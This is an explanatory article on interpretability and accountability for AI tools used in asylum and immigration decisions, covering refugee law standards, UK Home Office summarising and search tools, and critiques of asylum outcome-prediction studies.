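# Interpretability and accountability requirements for AI tools used in immigration and asylum decisions

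## How protection claims are decided and where AI tools enter

Interpretability and accountability requirements for AI tools in immigration and asylum are the legal and technical conditions that determine both whether a person can find out what a tool contributed to a decision about them and who has to answer for it. Governments use these tools to sort visa applications, check identities, summarise interviews and search reports on foreign countries. Many of the people affected want to visit, study or work, while others are asking a state not to send them back to a place where they may face prison, torture or death.

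Refugee status determination is the procedure by which a state, or the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), decides whether a person is a refugee. Its unusual features, especially a standard of proof well below that of an ordinary civil court, affect what any AI tool can usefully do.

### Who is a refugee

Most such procedures start from the definition of a refugee in Article 1A(2) of the 1951 Refugee Convention. A refugee is a person outside the country of their nationality who has a "well-founded fear of being persecuted" because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group, and who cannot, or because of that fear will not, seek that country's protection. For a stateless person, the relevant country is the one where they used to live. The original text covered only events before 1951, which states widely understood to mean events in Europe. A 1967 Protocol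 removed those limits. According to UNHCR's *The 1951 Refugee Convention*, 146 countries are party to the Convention and 147 to the Protocol.

Whether a person meets the refugee definition depends on the reason for the harm as well as the harm itself. A man who fears a violent creditor may be in real danger and still fall outside the definition, although human rights law may protect him on other grounds.

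Article 33 of the Convention adds the rule of non-refoulement, which forbids states from returning a refugee to a territory where their "life or freedom would be threatened" for one of the same five reasons. If an official wrongly refuses a refugee, the state may then breach this rule by returning them, and a court can do little about it after they have arrived.

### How much a claimant has to prove

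The test depends partly on the claimant's state of mind, because it requires "fear". The fear must also be "well-founded" in the facts, which raises the question of how likely the harm must be. The US Supreme Court gave the best-known answer in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), a case about a Nicaraguan woman whose brother had been tortured and imprisoned for his politics. An immigration judge refused her asylum because she had not shown a "clear probability" that she would be persecuted too. The Supreme Court held that this was the wrong test for asylum. It borrowed an example from the legal scholar Atle Grahl-Madsen, in which a country's authorities kill every tenth adult man or send him to a remote labour camp. Any man who escapes that country has a well-founded fear of returning. The Court concluded that a fear can be well-founded even if the chance of being shot or tortured is only 10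 per cent.

If a hundred men escape that country and a government returns them all, about ninety come to no harm. An official who refused all hundred because each would probably be safe would have forecast about ninety cases correctly, but every refusal would be a legal error. A tool that picks the most likely outcome would make the same mistake. In *What "Real Risk" Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Maya Ellen Hertz, William Hamilton Byrne and Thomas Gammeltoft-Hansen argue that current models can pick out small risks across a large body of data, such as a financial portfolio, but are much worse at judging whether one individual faces an unlikely harm.

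The United States applies a higher standard to withholding of deportation, the remedy that corresponds to Article 33. The claimant must show that persecution is "more likely than not." Asylum has the lower threshold, but the government may refuse it at its discretion.

Britain used to apply a single low standard, "reasonable likelihood", to the whole asylum claim. For claims made since 28 June 2022, the Nationality and Borders Act 2022 divides the question in two. Caseworkers at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, decide these claims using its guidance, *Assessing credibility and refugee status in asylum claims* (2023). They first decide whether the claimant more likely than not has the characteristic they describe and in fact fears persecution because of it. The low standard now applies only to the second stage, when they decide whether there is a "real risk" of the harm on return.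 A caseworker who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that an arrest took place could once have accepted it as reasonably likely, but must now reject it before assessing the risk on return.

### Credibility and country information

People who flee seldom carry proof, so their own account is often the main evidence. The decision then depends heavily on credibility assessment, the official's judgment of whether to believe that account. The Home Office gives its caseworkers five indicators: sufficient detail, internal consistency, consistency with what is known about the country, consistency with other evidence, and plausibility. None of them is required. Caseworkers may not rely on demeanour, since some survivors of torture weep when they describe it and others show little emotion, and they may not reject a whole account because of one lie. They have to allow for trauma, shame, age, education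 and possible interpreting errors. If they still doubt a fact, they must consider giving the claimant the benefit of the doubt.

Country information consists of reports on conditions in the place the applicant has left. Decision-makers can use it to confirm that a demonstration happened or that a party is illegal. A lack of reports is harder to interpret. Where a government restricts the press, the absence of any report of an arrest is only weak evidence that the arrest did not happen.

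Kinchin (2024), in *The Human in the Feedback Loop*, follows the refugee law scholar Hilary Evans Cameron in calling this reasoning abductive, meaning that the decision-maker looks for the best explanation of incomplete evidence without first having to prove each step. In *Karanakaran* (2000), the English Court of Appeal told decision-makers to give uncertain evidence whatever weight it deserves and to carry their doubts through to the end. The first stage of the 2022 Act is in tension with that approach, since the caseworker must accept or reject each important fact along the way. Evans Cameron objects that the claimant's theory of the case is stated openly, while the official may never state the rival theory, typically that the claimant is lying in order to migrate for work, which leaves the claimant unable to rebut it.

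### One claim from registration to appeal

Ibrahim, a hypothetical claimant, is a 19-year-old student who handed out leaflets for an opposition party. Police held him for nine days. He has reached the United Kingdom with a phone but no passport.

**Registration.** Ibrahim registers his claim and has a short screening interview. An identity tool may compare his face or fingerprints with stored records or extract data from his phone. If he had given his age as 17, an age tool might have estimated it from a photograph. A triage score could then sort his file into a faster or slower stream. Triage does not require AI. In February 2023 the Home Office began using nationality to fast-track claims from six countries with high grant rates.

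**Interview and transcript.** Months later, a caseworker interviews Ibrahim at length. According to *Regular procedure* (Lenegan, 2026), caseworkers in the British system often appear by video link, and the interpreter may join from a third location. Legal aid does not normally pay for a lawyer to attend an adult's interview, so Ibrahim attends without one. The Home Office records the interview and must give him the recording. The official who decides the claim relies on the written record and may not have conducted the interview. An AI tool can enter the process here, using a language model to summarise the transcript. Suppose Ibrahim gave one date for his arrest at screening and another at interview, and explained that his country uses a different calendar. If the summary includes both dates but omits the explanation, the decision-maker sees a contradiction. Some European states have also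 experimented with lie detection at this stage, according to studies by Derya Ozkul cited by Hertz et al. on Verfassungsblog.

**Country research.** The caseworker now checks whether the police in Ibrahim's country detain people for leafleting. A policy search tool answers typed questions using official guidance and country information. If the answer mentions no such detentions, it may be because they do not happen, because nobody could report them, or because the search missed the passage that describes them.

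At the written decision stage, the caseworker decides which facts to accept, assesses the risk and, if the claim is refused, writes a refusal letter. An outcome predictor would be used here. This is a legal classifier, a model that assigns a case to a category such as "grant" or "refuse". Its developers train it on earlier decisions, so it estimates what officials or judges would probably decide. They have no set of correct answers to train it on because nobody has a reliable record of which past claimants really were at risk.

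**Appeal.** Ibrahim has 14 days to appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge looks at the facts afresh and can hear new evidence. An appeal normally suspends his removal, but he cannot appeal if the Home Office certifies his claim as "clearly unfounded". Any further appeal needs permission and must be on a point of law. A bill that reached the House of Lords on 18 November 2026 would create an Independent Immigration Appeals Authority and a single "core protection" status (Home Office, *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2026).

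Other countries arrange the steps differently, but most include an interview, country research, a reasoned decision and some way to challenge it. European Union member states have worked under a reformed common asylum system since 12 June 2026, according to the EU's asylum agency (EUAA, 2026).

### What is in use, and why governments want it

Several countries officially use identity and phone tools, within limits. In 2023, for example, Germany's Federal Administrative Court stopped the authorities from routinely extracting asylum seekers' phone data. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that in Britain every caseworker deciding claims received the policy search tool in July 2025, and the summarising tool followed in April 2026. Dutch caseworkers have a "case matcher", which ranks earlier files by the search terms they share with a new one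 and makes no prediction. Triage scores are used mainly in visa processing, and Canada did not apply its version to asylum claims when Kinchin wrote. Researchers have built outcome predictors for refugee claims, variously to expose bias among judges, help lawyers prepare cases or improve case management. Kinchin found no state using one to decide claims, but she thinks governments will probably come to use prediction to reduce their backlogs.

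Those backlogs are the core of the government's case, which is a serious one. Lenegan reports that 64,426 initial decisions were outstanding in Britain at the end of 2025, more than half of them for over six months. The human process against which the tools are judged is also often flawed. The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, reported "significant or fail errors" in 42 per cent of the decisions sampled in the year to May 2025. UNHCR reviewed 60 interviews and could not identify the full basis of the claim in 19. Judges decided 14,117 asylum appeals in 2025 and allowed 39.5 per cent. The audited decisions predate the general release of both British tools, so they mostly show how caseworkers performed without them.

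The Home Office also denies that the tools decide anything. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays a spokesperson's statement to the magazine WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and use AI only to navigate interview records and policy. This arrangement, usually called a human in the loop, answers the worry about automated refusals. It does less for Ibrahim, whose trouble began with the text the caseworker read. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), an investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, found that the Home Office does not tell claimants about the tools, so he may never learn that software wrote that text.

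### An asylum claim beside a visitor visa

Suppose Ibrahim's cousin applies for a visa to attend a wedding. If the application fails, she loses the fee and misses the wedding, but she can apply again. Her evidence is a bank statement, a letter from an employer and a travel history, all of which an official can check against a list. Automation has gone furthest with applications like hers because they are numerous and similar. Australia grants some simple visas with no official involved. Ibrahim's claim, by contrast, depends on testimony about events nobody documented and on a forecast about one person.

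Ibrahim can put his whole case to a judge, but his cousin ordinarily has no right of appeal if Britain refuses a visit visa. The cousin can only seek judicial review, in which a court checks whether the official took the right considerations into account and does not re-examine the merits. The visa applicant has less to lose, but is more likely to be assessed by a scoring tool and less likely to reach a judge who might notice the tool's error.

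### Four terms and three kinds of opacity

Interpretability, explanation, statement of reasons and accountability are easily confused. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs. An explanation is an account of why a model gave one particular output, such as which lines of Ibrahim's transcript led to the words "inconsistent about the date of arrest". A statement of reasons is the decision-maker's own account of the facts and law behind the decision, which in Ibrahim's case is the refusal letter. Accountability means that an identifiable authority must answer for the decision and that someone else, such as a judge or an inspector, can make that authority put things right.

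A state can supply one of these without the others. The refusal letter may give careful reasons without mentioning that the caseworker worked from a summary. A points table that any applicant could follow offers no accountability if nobody can challenge the total. A judge who hears Ibrahim in person may correct the mistake about the calendar without knowing that a model was involved. That would protect Ibrahim but leave the fault in place for the next claimant.

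*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) analysed systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, and distinguished three reasons why people may be unable to see how a tool works. The first is deliberate secrecy. Open Rights Group's *New report* (2026) accuses British officials of routinely citing national security to refuse requests for information about AI at the border or to redact the responses. The second is lack of technical knowledge. Ibrahim's solicitor, for example, probably would not understand the source code if she were given it. The third is how the model itself works. A large language model summarises a transcript through billions of arithmetical operations, and its own engineers cannot tell from them why the summary omits a sentence.

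Each cause needs its own remedy. Disclosure deals with secrecy, and would be nearly enough for a short list of visa rules. Training, or money for expert witnesses, makes up for missing knowledge. None of these helps much with complexity, where people depend on technical explanation methods whose accuracy is in question.

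## Why a refused applicant needs an explanation

When the Home Office refuses an applicant, it sends a letter giving its reasons. The government's best argument is that the law requires no further explanation, even if the caseworker used an AI tool. Caseworkers also consult colleagues, search engines and old files, and nobody expects a refusal letter to account for the influence of each. On this view, an official takes responsibility for the decision, and the reasons in the letter can be judged on their merits.

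Even critics accept part of this. In Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion on the two British tools, barristers agree that no problem arises if the caseworker properly considers all the original material. From what they know of current practice, they do not think caseworkers have delegated their judgment to the software.

A refusal letter can include only what its writer has seen. A caseworker who never saw Ibrahim's explanation about the calendar will hold the two dates against him in good faith. The barristers found no clear guidance telling caseworkers to read all the source material, and the summaries don't include references to the transcript. Having caseworkers read the whole transcript would satisfy the barristers, but it would reduce the time the tool saves.

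### Errors the applicant can catch

Illingworth points out that Ibrahim may correct the record of his interview but may not see the summary that the decision-maker reads, though he is often the best person to check it. One man in a study of refugees' memory described the same treatment by military police first as being "slapped around" and later as a bad beating. Kinchin and Mougouei (2022), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Refugee Status Determination?*, treat this as a change in phrasing, not in the facts. It would look like exaggeration in a summary that set the two versions side by side, but the man could clear it up in a sentence.

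Someone other than the applicant can sometimes spot such a mistake. A careful reader could find the missing calendar explanation by comparing the summary with the recording of Ibrahim's words. But few other people have much reason to do this, and the comparison would not reveal some errors. If Ibrahim called a party organiser "uncle" out of respect, only he is likely to notice that the summary wrongly describes the organiser as his relative.

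Before the caseworker decides, the applicant needs the text of the summary in a language he reads, with each statement tied to the lines of the transcript it came from. An account of the model's arithmetic would be useless to him. His lawyer also needs the question the caseworker typed into the policy search tool, the answer it returned and the documents that answer was based on, because the applicant may not know which details matter in law and cannot tell whether the tool missed a report about detained students.

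Officials can object that disclosure teaches people what to say. If applicants learned that naming a certain route lowered their triage score, agents who sell stories would coach clients to name another, and honest people with untidy accounts would look worse by comparison. That is a good reason to keep some scoring rules from the public, though the state can still show them to a judge or an inspector. But it is a poor reason to withhold Ibrahim's summary, which should contain only what he has already said on a recording. He might try to fix a real contradiction, but the caseworker can check any correction against the recording.

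### What a judge would have to see

The usual remedy for a caseworker's mistake is an appeal. Johari, a law lecturer writing on the Refugee Law Initiative's blog in 2026, argues that this remedy fails when neither the applicant nor the lawyer knows that a summary exists. They cannot challenge an error in a document they don't know about, so the right of appeal is "formally present but substantively void".

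That goes too far for a case like Ibrahim's, because he would see the disputed dates in the letter and could explain them at a full appeal hearing. The hidden influence does more damage when there is no such hearing. If the Home Office certifies his claim as clearly unfounded, or if a scoring tool contributes to the refusal of his cousin's visa, judicial review may be the only challenge left. A court can hardly tell from the refusal letter what evidence the official missed if the official who wrote it wrongly believed the summary was complete.

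The judge mostly needs a record that includes the summary or score as the official saw it, the version of the tool, and some sign of whether the official opened the transcript. A government can keep this record without understanding how the model works. Much of the explainability people ask for is ordinary record-keeping, and a language model's complexity doesn't excuse a government from doing it.

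### Bias that no single letter shows

If a tool summarised interviews in Tigrinya less accurately than interviews in Arabic, each refused Eritrean would get a letter about inconsistencies in their own account, and each letter would look reasonable. The pattern would appear only when someone compared hundreds of cases. Johari expects something like this, because general-purpose models learn mainly from English text, while some testimony passes through several layers of translation. He gives no error rates by language, so this remains a hypothesis, but the Home Office could test it.

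Hertz, Byrne and Gammeltoft-Hansen describe on Verfassungsblog how bias can also enter when a model relies on a neutral variable, such as a postcode, that correlates with a protected one, such as race. An explanation that named the postcode as the main influence on a score would be accurate, but the applicant could read it without suspecting that race played a part.

An auditor therefore needs data on many applicants: their nationalities and languages, the tool's inputs and outputs, and how a careful human would have read the same files. Outsiders find this data hard to get. Kinchin describes two researchers who tried to build a system to flag bias in refugee decisions. They had to rely on the Migration Agency, whose decisions they were examining, to explain its data, and the project failed. In Britain, the barristers complain that the Home Office released its tools after only limited bias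 testing and has published neither an equality assessment nor the prompt, the standing instructions it gives the summarising model. Home Office experts checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries produced between April and July 2026, according to Open Rights Group. A sample that small might give a rough overall error rate, but splitting it by language may leave only a handful of cases for most groups.

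Defenders of the tools can answer that human decisions are opaque too, since nobody can inspect a caseworker's mind. A caseworker may refuse a claim on instinct and compose the reasons afterwards, and outcomes vary a good deal with who decides. With software, it is at least possible to run the same case again with one detail changed, which can't be done with an official. Kinchin and Mougouei describe a program called Themis that changes characteristics that ought to be irrelevant and counts how often the output changes as a result.

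This is a fair point about people, but it supports opening the tools to outside testing, since the advantage disappears if nobody outside the department can run the experiment. The results are also harder to interpret in asylum cases. As Kinchin notes, nationality, religion and ethnicity are often the reason for persecution, so an output that changes with them may be right. Lawyers would have to tell the testers which changes would be wrong.

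Written human reasons also make bad reasoning visible. Kinchin and Mougouei reproduce a refusal in which an official held a man's "nonchalant attitude" against him because he had not checked what happened after he left Iraq. Anyone who reads the refusal can see that assumption and challenge it. Kinchin and Mougouei add that people can question their own assumptions, even if many never do, whereas a model cannot and applies whatever bias its training data contained.

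### Reasons for a decision and explanations of a model

The remaining argument is that a state owes its reasons to anyone it sends back to a country they fear, even if its decision is correct and the reasons will change nothing.

Johari derives a related duty from non-refoulement. A state can obey that rule only if it can recognise who needs protection, which requires an accurate record. To keep the record accurate, the state has to disclose what its tools produce so that people can correct it. He also relies on minimum guarantees that UNHCR's Executive Committee set out in 1977, including information about the procedure, a competent interpreter and a right of appeal. These guarantees do not bind states as a treaty would and were not written with language models in mind, so the duty to disclose a summary is Johari's own inference. The inference is reasonable because a competent interpreter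 is there to ensure that the official receives what the applicant actually said, and a faulty summary prevents this just as a bad interpreter does.

The reasons for refusing asylum have to address the evidence. According to the barristers, English courts expect an asylum decision to show proper consideration of "every factor which might tell in favour of an applicant". Even an accurate explanation of a model cannot show that the decision-maker properly considered those factors.

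Kinchin's article gives the example of researchers studying Danish asylum appeals, who trained classifiers on a list of case characteristics, including whether the applicant had claimed asylum in another country before reaching Denmark. They built the models for research, but if an official used one as a guide, it might predict refusal, and an explanation method might correctly report that the earlier claim contributed most to the prediction. The official would still have no ground for refusing because, as Kinchin points out, the Refugee Convention does not require people to seek protection in the first safe country they reach. Regional agreements may make another state responsible for the claim, and a different story told in the first country may damage the applicant's credibility, but the official would have to establish either point from the file.

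The opposite failure is just as possible. Two conflicting dates can be a lawful reason for doubting someone, but in Ibrahim's case the reason would be false. An explanation of a model is checked against what the model computed, while a statement of reasons is checked against the evidence and the law. A caseworker needs an explanation of the model to decide how far to trust its output. The applicant always needs a statement of reasons, but needs an explanation of the model only when its output has helped to shape the decision.

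### Kinchin's objection to reasoning from past cases

Kinchin's main objection to outcome predictors is to how they treat a case, so better explanations would not answer it. Most of the predictors she reviews work by induction, inferring a general rule from many past instances.

Refugee decisions call instead for abduction, in which the official notices something puzzling in one person's account, thinks of possible explanations, and chooses the best one in light of background knowledge. Following Evans Cameron, Kinchin borrows John Josephson's tests for this kind of reasoning. They cover how clearly the leading explanation is better than the alternatives, how plausible it is when considered by itself, and how thorough the search for alternatives was. They also cover whether it would be better to gather more evidence before concluding, and how serious a mistake would be.

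Ibrahim's two dates may differ because he invented the arrest, because he used another calendar, because the interpreter made a mistake, or because nine days in a cell blurred his memory. A caseworker can ask him about it. The Danish researchers' list of characteristics included whether the case contained discrepancies, and the answer would be "yes" under all four explanations. An arrest record may also be evidence of persecution or count against the claimant as a sign of criminality, and Kinchin cites researchers who doubt that a model could distinguish the two from the context.

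When a model is trained on past decisions, its prediction about an applicant also depends on other people's fear, because each past outcome combines two findings, that the claimant was afraid and that the danger was real. The model has few examples to learn from for unusual claims, such as threats against one family in an otherwise peaceful region. If officials wrongly refuse many people of one nationality, a model trained on those refusals will recommend more of them, and these will become part of the next round of training data.

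A tool can raise similar worries even if it predicts nothing. Gudur's *Efficiency at What Cost?* reports experts' concern that the Dutch case matcher may lead officials to distrust claims unlike any earlier file, although caseworkers must assess the search results themselves.

Kinchin's argument is stronger against a classifier that recommends outcomes from a fixed list of characteristics than against AI in general. Experienced caseworkers also generalise from past cases, and a language model will list several explanations for a discrepancy if asked. Kinchin herself sees promise in Karen McGregor Richmond's proposal to map how the factors in a case bear on one another, which could leave the final decision to a person. Her objection still provides a practical test for any tool, which is whether the official using it remains likely to hear the explanation the applicant would have given.

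### A supporting role, and the cost of delay

Two years before that article, Kinchin had made a more hopeful case with the computer scientist Davoud Mougouei. They suggested that AI could sort country information and pick out outdated or biased sources, make interviews more uniform, test for bias, and show officials how uncertain a prediction is. One condition was that the law stop requiring claimants to prove that they feel fear, which software detects no better than people do. Another was that officials not come to expect corroboration just because software makes checking easy, since that would add to what a claimant has to prove.

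Drawing on Evans Cameron and her co-authors, Kinchin and Mougouei argue that showing uncertainty would lead to more grants only if the law resolved doubt in the claimant's favour. A British caseworker at the first stage of the 2022 test could easily treat "uncertain" as "not proved".

Hertz, Byrne and Gammeltoft-Hansen also favour a supporting role for AI, basing their argument on the "real risk" test. Prediction works when the future is regular enough to resemble the past, and they doubt this is true of asylum. They argue that language models add a further problem because developers generally build them to risk inventing an answer rather than admit uncertainty. A precise number can also mislead. A 12 per cent chance of a grant describes what officials tend to do, but a tired caseworker might read it as the chance of harm.

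Their remedy is to show the caseworker an explanation before the decision, with an alternative account for each possible outcome. An official inclined to refuse Ibrahim would have to consider the account in which he is telling the truth and say why it fails. That would reveal the rival theory which, as Evans Cameron complains, officials now leave unstated.

All of this takes time, and delay harms applicants too. A refugee who waits a year for a grant can't plan a life during that year. Waiting can also weaken a true claim. In a 2001 study that Kinchin and Mougouei describe, researchers interviewed refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia twice and found that discrepancies between the two accounts were common and that the time between interviews affected them. If faster paperwork brought Ibrahim's main interview forward by six months, it might help his credibility more than any explanation of the software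 would.

An applicant needs the explanation mainly when the state intends to refuse. Caseworkers could grant strong claims at once and send the AI tools' summary, search results and any score only to people who face refusal, giving them a week or two to reply. Some replies would prevent an appeal that might have taken months, while others would delay the decision by up to two weeks without changing it. The Home Office could test this on a few hundred cases to find out which is more common.

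## Models that predict asylum outcomes

Researchers build an outcome predictor from cases that officials or judges have already decided. They describe each case by features such as the applicant's nationality, the year and the court, or by the text of the decision, and give it a label, usually "granted" or "refused". An algorithm then adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The researchers keep some cases out of training and test the model on those, because a model that had only memorised its training cases would still pass a test on them. Accuracy is the share of the held-out cases in which the model's output matches the label.

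The best-known asylum studies used a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts cases with a series of simple questions, such as whether the judge granted at least three of the previous five claims. The trees differ because each learns from a different random sample of cases, and the forest combines their predictions.

### Three studies that report 82 per cent

Chen and Eagel (2017), in *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?*, used 492,903 US asylum hearings before 441 immigration judges to train and test a random forest model. Its 137 features covered the case, the court, the judge, the news, the weather and recent trends in decisions. For each year, they trained the model only on cases from earlier years, as a real forecaster would have to. By 2013 it predicted 82 per cent of outcomes correctly.

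Judges refused about three-quarters of the asylum claims in the paper's data, so a program that predicted refusal every time would have been right about 75 per cent of the time. The model's accuracy over the whole period, calculated from the paper's table of errors, was 78 per cent, only about three percentage points higher. The model predicted refusal for 30,009 people to whom judges gave asylum.

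Some features also contained information from the future. A judge's average grant rate, for example, included decisions the judge had not yet made. When Chen and Eagel removed these features, accuracy averaged 79 per cent over the period, but the weight of trend features fell from 49 to 27 per cent and that of nationality rose from about 2 to 10 per cent. The two versions had similar accuracy, but an explanation of which features mattered would differ between them.

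Chen and Eagel trace about 40 per cent of the errors to applicants from Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, at one New York court in the early 2000s. If they mean all the model's errors, that would be more than 40,000 hearings, which seems too many for one small group. The cause they suggest, the Second Congo War, is still plausible, because a model trained on earlier years cannot reflect that a country has just become more dangerous.

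Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017), in *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, tested how well a model could predict US asylum decisions on the day a case opened. They used 602,500 records, 35 per cent of them grants, and held back a fifth for testing. A random forest given only the judge's identity was correct 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for always predicting refusal. Adding nationality raised accuracy to 76 per cent, and adding the other features, such as the court and the applicant's language, raised it to 82 per cent. The abstract reports 80 per cent accuracy from judge and nationality alone, but the paper's results do not support that figure.

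The most predictable judges also tended to hold fewer hearings before deciding. Dunn and colleagues see this as a possible sign of snap judgments, although they acknowledge that any judge who refuses almost everyone is easy to predict.

*Machine Learning and Asylum Adjudications* (Katsikouli, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) analyses about 8,000 Danish appeals from 2003 to 2020 and presents the classifiers that Kinchin criticises. The published summaries do not identify the judges, so the features describe only the applicant and the case. The researchers tried six kinds of model on every combination of 13 features, roughly 8,000 combinations. On a sample with equal numbers of grants and refusals, the best random forest reached 82 per cent, while no naive Bayes model, a simpler kind, exceeded 62 per cent. A researcher who had tried only naive Bayes would have concluded that Danish decisions were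 hard to predict. The 82 per cent is also probably due partly to luck, because it is the highest of several thousand scores.

All three papers report 82 per cent accuracy, but always predicting refusal would have scored 75 per cent on Chen and Eagel's data, 65 per cent on Dunn's and 50 per cent on the balanced Danish sample. The lower the grant rate, the higher the score from always predicting refusal. In a larger Danish dataset that *SIDU-TXT* (2024) describes, the appeals board rejected 83 per cent of 14,987 cases, so this method would score 83 per cent.

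Another weakness of the Danish summaries is that the board wrote them after it had decided. It has a reason to mention discrepancies when it refuses a claim and may leave them out when it grants one, so "contains discrepancies" partly reflects the outcome. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan describe the use of AI to predict court decisions as inaccurate, hard to evaluate and subject to common machine-learning errors.

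These studies are dated. Current language models can read a whole case file and would probably predict better than a random forest from 2017, though they would still be predicting the same asylum outcomes.

### What the label records

The label records only the adjudicator's decision, because the danger an applicant would face on return is usually unknown. People who receive protection stay, so no one finds out what would have happened to them if they had returned. Governments usually have no further records of the people they send back.

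Suppose 100 people apply for asylum and 40 of them need protection. Officials grant 30 of those 40 claims, wrongly refuse the other ten, and grant five claims from people who do not need protection. If accuracy is measured against the officials' decisions, a model that copied them exactly would score 100 per cent, even though it would refuse ten people who need protection. A model that decided every case correctly would disagree with the officials 15 times and score 85 per cent, so a developer choosing by accuracy would pick the model that repeats the officials' mistakes.

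Developers who trained a model on Home Office refusals could correct some of its labels by changing those for refusals that judges overturned on appeal. They would still miss wrong refusals that the applicant did not pursue on appeal or that the judge upheld.

*ImmigrationReason* (Afsharrad, 2026) has more detailed labels, though it does not cover asylum. It contains 12,375 decisions of a US appeals office on work-based immigration petitions, mainly from people who claim extraordinary ability or say that their work serves the national interest. For each legal criterion, it records what the original officer and the appeals office found. It also includes nearly 9,000 quotations in which the appeals office criticised the officer, for instance for ignoring evidence. Researchers could use these to train a model to look for mistakes in refusals, which would be more useful to an applicant than a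 forecast of refusal. Afsharrad also suggests using the dataset to predict outcomes, but warns that recent decisions state the result in their opening paragraph. If that paragraph is left in, a test would measure only whether the model can find the result there.

The appeals office expressly left about 20 per cent of the criteria undecided because another point had settled the case. Labelling those criteria either "met" or "not met" would be inaccurate. Asylum refusals have a similar problem. If a caseworker disbelieves Ibrahim's account of his arrest, the refusal letter may contain little about the risk to a student who really had been arrested. The case would be labelled "refused" whether or not the caseworker had assessed that risk.

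### How much depends on who decides

Ten years before the first two of these prediction studies, "Refugee Roulette" (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, showed how much the outcome these models predict depends on who decides the case. It compared US asylum officers in the same building and judges in adjacent courtrooms, and found large differences in grant rates even among applicants of the same nationality. Female judges granted asylum at a rate 44 per cent higher than male judges, according to the summary in *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (Raman, Vera and Manna, 2022). A 2016 review by the US Government Accountability Office, the federal audit agency, found similar variation after allowing for the court and the type of case.

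Differences in caseload can't easily explain these findings, because courts generally assign cases to judges at random. Over hundreds of cases, each judge in a court should see much the same mix. Suppose one judge grants 60 per cent of claims and another in the same court grants 20 per cent. If both had decided the same 100 cases, they would have disagreed on at least 40. If each case has one right answer, one of them must be wrong in each disagreement, so they average at least 20 errors each. A model that learns each judge's habits will reproduce those errors, which will make it more accurate at predicting the judges' decisions.

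Raman and colleagues also tried to measure the influence of politics, using nearly six million US immigration proceedings. They treated two cases as similar if the applicants had the same nationality and appeared in the same court within the same five-year period. Their consistency score measures how often other judges decided similar cases the same way. Their partisanship score measures how often similar cases had the opposite result in a different political climate, that is, under a president of the other party or when the state had voted the other way. They report explaining 58.54 per cent of the variation in decisions, but attribute this figure to both scores in one place and to partisanship alone in another. They conclude that outcomes depend mostly on the judge and the political climate rather than the merits.

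The data cannot support so strong a conclusion. Raman and colleagues had no information on the merits of the claims, so a Honduran who had fled a death threat and one who had fled poverty would count as similar. The definition of the partisanship score is also flawed. If judges granted 20 per cent of similar claims under every president, politics would make no difference, yet each granted claim would score 0.8, because 80 per cent of the comparison cases were refused, and each refused claim would score 0.2. Because the score depends on the decision, it will seem to explain the decision even when politics has no effect. Politics may well matter a good deal, but the evidence about individual judges is much stronger.

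Judges' habits also show up outside immigration. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) trained models on 18,937 French child custody rulings, an area where the law gives judges wide discretion. Models trained on a single judge's past rulings did better than a general model trained on 20 to 100 times as many examples, and the patterns they learned did not carry over to other judges.

The computer scientist Claire Barale has studied whether such patterns amount to unfairness, using Canadian refugee decisions. She and her co-authors built AsyLex, a collection of 59,112 documents from 1996 to 2022, according to the survey *Natural Language Processing for the Legal Domain* (2024). In *When Fairness Isn't Statistical*, Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025) applied three common methods to it. They analysed the features of cases, grouped decisions by similarity of meaning, and trained models to predict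 outcomes. The methods gave different and sometimes contradictory signals. The predictive models often used contextual and procedural features more than legal ones, and the grouping did not capture the legal reasoning.

Barale and colleagues argue that consistent decisions are not necessarily fair. A tribunal could consistently refuse everyone from one country. A pattern in decisions does not prove bias either, because the factors behind it may be legitimate. Religion and nationality help to predict Danish asylum outcomes, for example, but Katsikouli and colleagues stress that both can be legally relevant. An auditor who used only one method could report bias or no bias depending on the method.

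### From a predicted chance to a decision

Many classifiers produce a probability, which developers commonly turn into a yes or no with a cut-off of 0.5. That cut-off is suitable when both kinds of error are equally bad. Asylum law does not weigh them equally, which is one reason it sets the standard of proof for future harm well below a 50% chance.

A short calculation shows where the cut-off should go if one error is worse than the other. Let p be the probability that a person needs protection, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. A grant is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(wrong grant). A refusal is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C(wrong refusal). Granting is the better choice when

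(1 − p) × C(wrong grant) < p × C(wrong refusal).

Solving for p gives the threshold above which an official should grant:

p* = C(wrong grant) / (C(wrong grant) + C(wrong refusal)).

The threshold p* is the probability that a claim is valid above which granting it does less expected harm than refusing it. If a wrong refusal and a wrong grant are equally bad, p* is 0.5. If a wrong refusal is nine times as bad, p* is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. Ministers may consider a wrong grant more serious than that ratio implies, because of public spending or because they fear encouraging weak claims. If a wrong refusal is only three times as bad, p* is 0.25, which is still half the usual cut-off of 0.5.

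The ratio of 1 to 9 happens to give the same 10 per cent as *Cardoza-Fonseca*, but the Supreme Court did not reach that figure by weighing one kind of error against the other. In law, the ninety men in its example who would have come to no harm were also refugees, so protecting them was not an error. The formula is useful mainly because it shows the value judgment in any cut-off. A department that used a cut-off of 0.5 would be treating returning someone to torture as no worse than admitting someone who would have been safe.

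Applying this threshold to an outcome predictor's output would be a serious mistake, because the chance of a grant and the chance of persecution are different quantities. If a judge believes every applicant's account and grants every claim with a risk of persecution above 10 per cent, an applicant who faces a 15 per cent risk has a nearly 100 per cent chance of a grant. With a judge who refuses almost everyone, the same applicant's chance might be 5 per cent.

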